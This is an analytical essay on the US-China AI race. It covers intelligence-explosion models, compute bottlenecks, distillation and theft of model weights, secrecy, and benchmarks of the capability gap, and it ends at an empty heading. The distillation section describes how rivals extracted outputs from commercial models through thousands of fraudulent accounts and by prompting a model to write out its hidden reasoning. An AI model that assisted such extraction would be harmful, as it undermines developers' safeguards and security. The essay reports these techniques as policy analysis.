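AI could also speed up AI research, but only briefly. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 per cent, and further improvements to it can never bring the cut above 50 per cent. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, for instance, can at most double its efficiency.

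Progress might also be fastest in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without spreading to the rest of the economy. That could give the leading country an advantage in cyber conflict long before it made the country much richer. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI is improving AI but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. The evidence so far is consistent with this view, though most of it comes from a period when people still directed nearly all the research.

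### The dispute over experiments

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for a rapid takeoff. Like Chan and colleagues, Forethought expects developers to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and to improve software without waiting for new chip factories.

The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, and a developer gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments. How much this helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers could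 more than double it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how far additional researchers can make up for limited compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive. OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside final training runs, and Chinese companies seem to divide theirs similarly. These figures show that developers value experiments highly, but not how much a developer could achieve with better-chosen experiments or with improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for an existing model.

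*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a randomised trial in which a developer gives its teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Training compute could also become a limit. In an extreme case the paper describes, a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough compute to use it. Automated researchers might then discover excellent methods that nobody could use until more data centres were ready.

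### What an explosion would require

In Ord's analysis, growth could become infinite on a definite date or only be faster than exponential, depending on the *generation time*, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if it rises without limit and the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each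 round adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but better pre-training takes months and new chipmaking technology can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times could not get any shorter, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to end any such growth spurt, but say nobody knows when.

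In a race, this sequence would make the lead compound for a time and then erode. If a follower stays six months behind on the same path, cutting the doubling time from six months to one month widens the capability gap from 2-fold to 64-fold, and the gap stays at 64-fold while growth is steady. When the leader levels off, the follower catches up if it faces the same ceiling. The two might level off at different points, because, as Ord notes, progress could stall well short of any fundamental limit, perhaps for lack of training data.

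Two governments could therefore agree that an explosion was coming and still disagree about the lead, if one cared about when the advantage was largest and the other about the end. A leader that could do something irreversible with a 64-fold advantage would not mind losing it later.

### What the follower gets from the same technology

The measurements of Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how far Chinese developers have automated their research. If a follower were six months behind Anthropic on the same path, AI would have led less than 1 per cent of its research work in August 2026, as it did at Anthropic in February. The follower might have been much further along if it could use released models, which is the core of Whitfill's argument that self-improvement helps followers.

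At present, the leader gains only a modest research advantage from keeping its best models to itself. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9 per cent, a five-point lead over the best model the follower can use makes the leader's researchers about 1.5 times as productive as the follower's. That raises the leader's total research effort by about 15 per cent if researchers account for a third of it. If the loop were strong enough to sustain itself, each point would raise total research effort by 15 per cent, and a five-point lead would more than double it. A follower would then gain much more from access to the leader's models, and the leader would gain more from keeping them private.

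Compute probably matters more. While people do the research, a country short of chips can partly make up for it with talented researchers. Once AI does the research, the country needs chips to run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. The table shows the effect on a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but an eleventh of the compute, the ratio Anthropic hopes tighter controls would produce. It again assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally, and that both sides have equally good models.

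| How easily researchers can replace experiments | Follower's research effort when people do the research | Follower's research effort when AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity of 2) | 42% of the leader's | 9% of the leader's |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 30% | 9% |
| With difficulty (elasticity of 0.5) | 17% | 9% |

Automation hurts the follower in every row, and most where experiments constrain research least, because human researchers had been the best substitute for chips there. Extra research has diminishing returns, so the two sides' speeds of progress would differ less than their research efforts. Even so, the follower's disadvantage from automation is a stronger reason to expect the leader to benefit than the leader's exclusive use of new models, and it would remain even if the leader shared those models.

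### Two blocs that speed each other up

So far, the follower has only received the leader's advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also considers what the leader gets back. Its model has a *reproduction number*, much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that still improves the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects fade.

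In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that a self-amplifying loop exists, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress. A loop can still matter if its reproduction number never reaches 1. In one example, such a loop cuts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years to 53. In the example with the strongest feedback, the transition takes less than half a year.

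When developers learn from one another, the whole network can have a higher reproduction number than any of its members. In the paper's scenario of global competition, each bloc's own number is below the threshold, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the joint number to about 1.15.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each advance in the leading country produces 0.9 of an advance there in the next round, each advance in the following country produces 0.8 there, and each advance in either country produces 0.3 in the other. The joint reproduction number is then also about 1.15. If the leader starts with one advance and the follower with none, the leader makes 1.07 advances in the fourth round, a number that is still growing, and the follower makes 0.83.

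If the leader seals itself off completely, it gains only 0.66 after four rounds, and the follower gains nothing. This slows the leader down but leaves it 0.66 ahead instead of 0.24. The leader also loses what it would have learned from the follower's discoveries. It would do better to hide its own work and keep reading what the follower publishes, although it would still miss out on the follower's improvements to its ideas.

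Partial secrecy might not be enough to break the joint loop. In this example, the leader would have to block more than three-quarters of what flows to the follower before the joint reproduction number fell below 1. If the leader's own reproduction number were already above 1, its loop would still grow even if it cut itself off from the follower. Whether secrecy would slow a leader much therefore depends on the leader's own reproduction number, which nobody has measured.

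The paper describes its scenarios as illustrative, and there are no direct estimates of how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. Crossing the threshold also does not necessarily cause an explosion. The competition scenario assumes that a transfer takes a year to take effect, so at a reproduction number of 1.15, an improvement's effect can grow by at most 15 per cent a year, although the reproduction number changes during the simulation.

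Of the paper's three scenarios, global competition reaches human-level AI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for an open network of developers and 10.4 for closed laboratories. The open network then takes only 2.8 years to reach superintelligence, despite having the lowest research effort of the three, compared with 4.4 for global competition and 6.1 for closed laboratories. These times follow from the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the comparison shows that a government trying to stay ahead might want a different amount of openness from one trying to reach a given level of AI quickly.

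### Observations that would move the forecasts

If a developer's software improved at an increasing rate while its staff and compute stayed constant, that would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than faster progress on benchmarks, which could come from more chips. A controlled trial showing that each new model raised total research effort by more than the threshold would also be evidence, and more convincing than another staff survey. Ord suggests that governments require developers to report their generation times. If those times kept falling, the period of acceleration he describes would probably still be under way.

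The opposite forecast would gain support if the share of work that AI leads kept rising while research output did not, or if review and experiments took up most of the time AI saved. It would also gain support if AI quickly ran out of easy improvements to existing systems and found few new methods.

The lead depends mostly on how much AI speeds up one developer's research compared with another's. If the follower's lag in months grows as AI takes over more of the research, even though the follower's share of the world's compute has not fallen, that would support the view that the leader gains most. If a follower with few chips used released models to automate its own research and kept the same lag or shortened it, that would support the view that leads erode. If a leader closed itself off and then slowed down without losing staff or compute, that would be evidence that it had depended on its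 rivals' work more than it realised.

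## Whether the leader can keep its advances to itself

A rival can acquire an AI developer's advances by training its own models on the outputs of the developer's models, stealing the developer's model weights, reading its papers or hiring its researchers. Some of these routes give the rival a finished capability, such as skill at writing code, while others give it the ability to make the next model, which takes methods, data and experience as well as chips. A follower that gets only finished capabilities can stay close behind but has to wait for the leader to produce each one, whereas a follower that also learns how to make them can keep advancing if the leader stops.

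### What one model can learn from another

To distil a model, a developer sends it many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the weaker one the *student*.

Learning from a teacher model's answers takes much less computation than learning by trial and error. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. To train it on its own successes, the developer has to generate about a thousand attempts for each success and then identify which one succeeded. If the teacher solves the problem half the time, the developer needs only about two attempts per success, and the teacher's answer may also show the steps that led to it.

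In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared distillation with training by trial and error. Its large reasoning model, R1, scored 79.8 per cent on a set of American mathematics competition problems. A model about a twentieth of R1's size scored 72.6 per cent after training on some 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. Another model of that size, trained by trial and error, scored 47.0 per cent. Distillation therefore gave the smaller model most of R1's ability in this kind of mathematics. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

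A model trained on another model's answers learns much less about tasks that those answers don't cover. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several small models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought many of the models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training examples barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, because they had copied its style better than its knowledge. The models were tiny by current standards, so the effect may be weaker now. The need for wide coverage still helps explain why developers that distil on a large scale send millions of requests to the model they are copying.

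### The American accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |
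| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So a follower can start copying a capability almost as soon as the leader sells it. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly.

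DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, but their number is a poor guide to their value, because a small set of good examples can be useful. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models.

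In some of the requests that Anthropic detected, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria instead of supplying answers itself. A student model can practise with these grades, learning which of its own attempts were good. According to Anthropic, companies that distil may also ask for tens of thousands of new tasks for a student to practise on. This kind of help brings a company closer to being able to make the next model than answers alone do, because the student is no longer limited to what its teacher wrote. It also requires more chips, because the student has to practise.

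On 8 September, three American agencies made a broader accusation in a joint advisory: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MeriTalk reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

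China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of double standards, because American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, though Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports.

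Beijing's defence of the technique does not address the more specific charge that the companies used false accounts and broke the sellers' terms. But a forecast of the lead depends on how much the outputs helped the companies, not on how they obtained them.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The American agencies argued that distillation must be "the critical core" of these companies' work because the campaigns were so large and sophisticated, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The scale shows that the companies thought distillation was worth the effort, but not how good their models would have been without it. Billions of tokens are also a small part of the data used to train a large model. DeepSeek has said it used 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage of training V3.

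An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design, The Straits Times reports.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, took a similar view in testimony to Congress in April. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he called the campaigns serious but argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. He pointed to Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise, such as a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens of text at once with far less computing. He also listed smuggled chips and rented foreign computing among the likely reasons Chinese developers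 have stayed close.

A direct measurement would require comparing two versions of the same Chinese flagship model, one trained with the outputs of American models and one without. Only the developers could run that comparison, and they have little reason to publish the results.

Distillation may also matter more than it used to. It mostly helps with post-training, the stage that refines what a model can do after it has learned from a huge body of text. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026, while the share for pre-training, the first stage, would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. If so, distillation can now spare a follower some of the work that uses most of the leader's compute, though the follower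 still has to build a base model good enough to learn from the examples.

Better evidence is emerging because American developers made distillation harder during 2026. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests the outputs of American models were important to GLM-5.5, but it is one anonymous account. In the same week, Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size.

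The delay also doesn't quite match what Chan expected. He told VOA that limits on distillation would mostly slow the smaller updates between flagships, while limits on foreign computing would slow the flagships themselves because they need long pre-training runs. New American rules on foreign data centres took effect in November, so it will be hard to use later release dates to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the rules.

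Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers some months on the skills they targeted, but it probably doesn't account for most of what they can do. If it made up half of all diffusion, stopping it would add about three months to the catch-up time in Gan's model.

Treasury Secretary Bessent went further in September, saying that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a developer that only imitated. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned Chinese developers that relying too much on distillation could leave them dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But the innovations Chan describes suggest that the leading Chinese companies do more than imitate, and a company can distil its rival's model while working on better methods of its own.

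### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A follower that steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including skills nobody would have thought to ask it about. The leader also loses control over how the follower uses the model, because the follower doesn't have to get past account checks or safeguards.

Both model weights and methods have leaked or been stolen. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Known cases are a weak guide to the total, because successful thefts may go undetected.

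CNN reports that Google's threat intelligence group warned in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out five levels of security. They expected developers to need government help to reach the highest, which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A government forecasting the lead should probably treat theft by such a state as a real possibility, even if it knows of no successful attempt.

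Whether a follower that steals a model can keep up afterward depends on how many chips it has and whether it also has the leader's methods. Suppose the leader's software becomes three times as efficient each year and its compute grows fourfold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. The follower improves at the same rates but has an eleventh of the chips, and its methods are a year old. It can put only a thirty-third as much effective compute into a new model, which leaves it about 17 months behind.

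| What the follower steals | Calendar lag just after the theft | Calendar lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 months | 17 months |
| Weights only | None | 17 months |
| Methods only | 17 months | 12 months |
| Weights and methods | None | 12 months |

If the follower steals only the weights, it catches up immediately but cannot yet train an equally good model. The lag then grows by a month each month, because the leader keeps improving its models while the follower keeps using the stolen one. After 17 months, the follower's own programme produces a model as good as the stolen one, but the follower is again 17 months behind. Stolen methods have no effect until the follower trains a new model with them, but they then shorten the lag by about five months for as long as both sides' methods keep improving at the same rate.

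The example probably understates the value of the weights. It assumes the follower neither improves the stolen model nor uses it for research, but the follower could train it further, distil it as much as it liked and have it help design a successor. These uses matter more as AI takes over research. Once AI does most of the research, a follower that steals the weights also gets the leader's best AI researchers, though with an eleventh of the leader's chips it could run only an eleventh as many copies.

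Even a temporary gain could matter. A follower with the leader's best hacking model would have months to use it, and the leader might not know the follower had it.

### Papers, open models and people

Publishing a method helps other developers build their next models. American companies used to publish much of their best work, but Kyle Chan reports that they now share less of their latest findings. Chinese developers still issue detailed technical reports with many of their models. DeepSeek published a design that reduces the computation a model needs to handle long texts, and other Chinese developers, including Z.AI, have adopted it. American developers can read the same reports. Current publishing practices therefore seem to favour the leader, which can learn from its rivals while revealing little.

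Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, also come mostly from the follower. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and American companies have less commercial reason to release strong models this way. Downloading a model gives the user its capabilities without the cost of training, but not the data or experience that went into it.

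This means that open weights do little to bring American advances to China directly, but they could spread those advances to many other countries once Chinese developers have learned from them. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese developers learn from American systems and then release capable open models that are adopted around the world. This spread may be slowing, though, since Anthropic observes that Chinese developers have started to keep their best models to themselves.

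When researchers move, they take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Most of the movement is towards the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to figures that Qian cites. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have fewer chips for experiments, so they struggle to attract people back.

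Some influential people have still returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Qian considers such examples selective and sees little sign of a general talent drain. That is a good argument about the number of researchers, but a weaker one about the knowledge they take with them. An American developer that hires 20 people from China and loses one to a Chinese rival gains a net 19 researchers, but the one who leaves may know most of its methods.

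### Ways to close the routes

American developers have concentrated on distillation, which they can act against themselves. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers hide this text or show only a summary because a student model can learn a great deal from it. Rivals have tried to recover it. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked the attempt partly to people associated with Moonshot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a feature in October 2026 that stops users from altering the history of a conversation. This makes the reasoning harder to extract.

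Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds that fraudsters most often faked. The resellers are hard to stop because they replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Attempts to distil Claude continued after the February disclosure. Anthropic later reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. That is about 12 times the February figure, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

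The same article reports that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil. One developer can therefore protect its own advances without protecting the national lead. If three American companies have models of similar quality and two of them block distillation, the follower can use the third. How much the follower can gain depends on how far it is behind the best model it can still distil.

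The American government could force the companies to act together, but by late 2026 it had done more about chips than about outputs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April White House memo that accused China-based groups of such campaigns. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers. Bessent later threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not listed any company over distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and a ban would also apply to American companies that use it to make cheap versions of their own models.

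The November rule instead requires a licence before certain foreign data centres can provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Anthropic argues that limits on chips also limit distillation, because large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. Training on the extracted answers and practice by trial and error do need such chips, but collecting the answers depends less on them, because the leader's own chips produce the answers.

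Restricting who can use a model is the strictest measure short of keeping it secret. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. A rival that can't query a model can't distil it, so it has to steal the model, recruit someone who knows how it works or develop the capability independently.

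### What secrecy costs

Chan says that American companies have earned far more direct revenue than Chinese ones because they keep their models' weights private. But this has limited adoption of their models, since developers who want a cheap model they can adapt often choose a Chinese one. Airbnb's customer service system, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Withholding a model from customers costs more. Suppose a developer's revenue triples each year because its models keep getting better. If it delays every release by three months, its revenue also runs three months behind, which makes it about 24 per cent lower at any given date. The loss would be greater if another American company sold an equally good model in the meantime.

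The delay might still be worthwhile. If a follower needs four months to copy a capability after its release, delaying the release by three months extends the follower's lag to seven. Whether a government would accept the delay depends on what it wants the lead for. Seven months might be enough to repair vulnerable software before a rival gets the same hacking tools. The delay seems not to be worthwhile for a country that cares more about selling AI to the rest of the world, because it would hold back its best product for a quarter of every year.

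### A frontier that nobody else can see

Secrecy also makes the follower less sure of how far behind it is. If the leader releases all its models, the follower can estimate the gap by testing them, but if the leader keeps its best systems in-house, those tests give only a minimum estimate.

A leader's private knowledge of its own advances can prevent an agreement. In the example with 100 units to divide, the leader gets 90 later if its lead compounds and 50 if it erodes, and each side loses 5 by waiting. Suppose the leader knows whether it has a hidden system that will make its lead compound, while the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The follower then expects the leader to get 70 and will concede up to 75. A leader without the system would accept as little as 45, so it gains from the follower's uncertainty. A leader with the system will not accept less than 85, so the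 two sides cannot agree, although the follower would concede up to 95 if it knew about the system.

If the leader refuses an offer of 75, the follower might take this as evidence that the hidden system exists, though a cautious follower would allow for the possibility that the leader has no such system and is refusing in the hope of a better offer.

The leader faces uncertainty too, now that Chinese developers are keeping more of their best models private. Qian describes a persistent worry in Washington that China has a secret advantage that tests miss, even though Chinese models still score months behind on those tests. If the American government shares that worry, it may want a larger lead before it accepts any limit on its own companies.

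A leader can announce a model without releasing it, which limits the outputs that rivals can train on. Mythos Preview had an effect in China even though developers there could not openly use it. According to Anthropic, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Firefox's makers fixed bugs with the model, which gave some outside support to the claims about its capability. Such results from partners can persuade a rival that a capability exists. They are much less useful for judging how soon the leader's next model will arrive, and the two governments' forecasts depend on that timing.

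## The American-Chinese gap since 2023 and how each side reads it

The main measures of how far Chinese models are behind American ones all show the United States ahead, but they use different units and differ on whether the gap is shrinking. A government can therefore use them to support either forecast, that an AI lead compounds or that it erodes.

### The main measurements

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compares the best models from each country on its Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier of the index was American.

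For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. From January to May, the best open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. This gap approximates the one between the two countries, because the best open models were Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, scored 151.6, slightly more than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

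A lag of four months and a gap of 8 points don't quite match. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress. Part of the difference arises because scores rise in jumps. The first American model to beat Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did so five months earlier and by almost 2 points. A lag measured in months ignores that margin.

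The American government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results, from different tests, suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared its model for those.

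CAISI says American developers tend to lead by roughly eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but noted that the gap on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis had stayed fairly steady.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in a narrower field, using 70 tests of specific cyber skills. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. Open models were somewhat further behind on long simulated attacks.

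Two other series use percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) report figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a figure from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Series | What it compares | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
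|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | Best Chinese and American models | None | 7 months on average, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI, by openness | Best open and closed models | None | 4 months and 8 points on average, January–May 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | None in months | About 8 months, May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, July 2026 |
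| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese shortfall in performance | 9% in May 2026, 6% in June | About 3%, October 2026 |
| Stanford AI Index | Top Chinese and American models | None | 2.7%, April 2026 |

The percentages suggest that China has almost caught up. The lags in months support this much less, since only the cyber series shows a clear decline. There were also signs of a reversal late in the year. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

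### Kimi K3, third in July and ninth in September

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It immediately beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, a site that ranks AI models. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's general text leaderboard, and cost 40 per cent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months.

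A week later, the British and American testing bodies published a much less impressive result for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

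That comparison probably overstates the difference for an ordinary attacker. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards on.

Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index soon after its release. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

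Someone who expects the lead to erode can accurately point out that a Chinese company came within weeks of the American frontier in commercially valuable work, at a lower price. Someone who expects the lead to grow can reply, also accurately, that four American companies overtook the Chinese company's model, Kimi K3, within two months, and that it had never been close to the frontier in cyber attack.

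The drop from third to ninth is weaker evidence than it sounds. A rank doesn't show how far apart the models are, and a single American company can push a rival down several places by releasing several models. Even a follower that keeps pace would be expected to drop between releases. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind on the day it appears. The developer is then ten months behind just before its next release, and seven months behind on average. The gap will look nearly closed in the week of a release, but five months later the United States will seem to be pulling away.

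A fairer method is to compare the gap at one Chinese release with the gap at another. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it scored about 3 points below the best American model then available on Epoch AI's index. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the gap was about 6 points, and it rose to nearly 8 when GPT-5.5 Pro was released. The gap grew by this measure, but each score is uncertain by several points, so two releases are not enough to establish a trend.

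### Why the same tests support both readings

A percentage shortfall depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an average of 2 per cent less than GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests. It scored 46 per cent less on the tests of cyber skills, abstract reasoning and translating programs into other programming languages, and 17 per cent less across all nine tests.

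Test scores near the maximum understate differences in ability. On the scale that CAISI uses to combine its tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If that ratio stayed constant while both sides improved, the follower would solve about 40 per cent of the tasks in a test when the leader solved 90 per cent, about 88 per cent when the leader solved 99 per cent, and almost 99 per cent when the leader solved 99.9 per cent. The difference in scores would fall from about 50 percentage points to 1, even though the follower had not gained on the leader.

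Part of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure may be an effect of this kind, if the tests behind it did not get harder as models improved. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because UK AISI measured the gap in months and also found that it had narrowed.

Unreleased models also distort the measured lag. If American developers finish a model four months before releasing it and Chinese developers finish theirs one month before, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. When Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The true lag could be shorter than the measured one if Chinese developers hold models back for longer than American developers do.

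A constant lag in months also hides a growing capability gap when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. A seven-month lag equalled about 4 points before the change and about 8 points after it. This acceleration can explain only a past increase in the gap, because the best score has risen at a roughly constant rate since September 2024.

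Together these series suggest that the lag has mostly been between four and ten months, with no clear trend. Forecasts that the lead will compound or erode therefore depend more on expectations about chips, secrecy and automated research than on the test results.

### What Chinese developers expect

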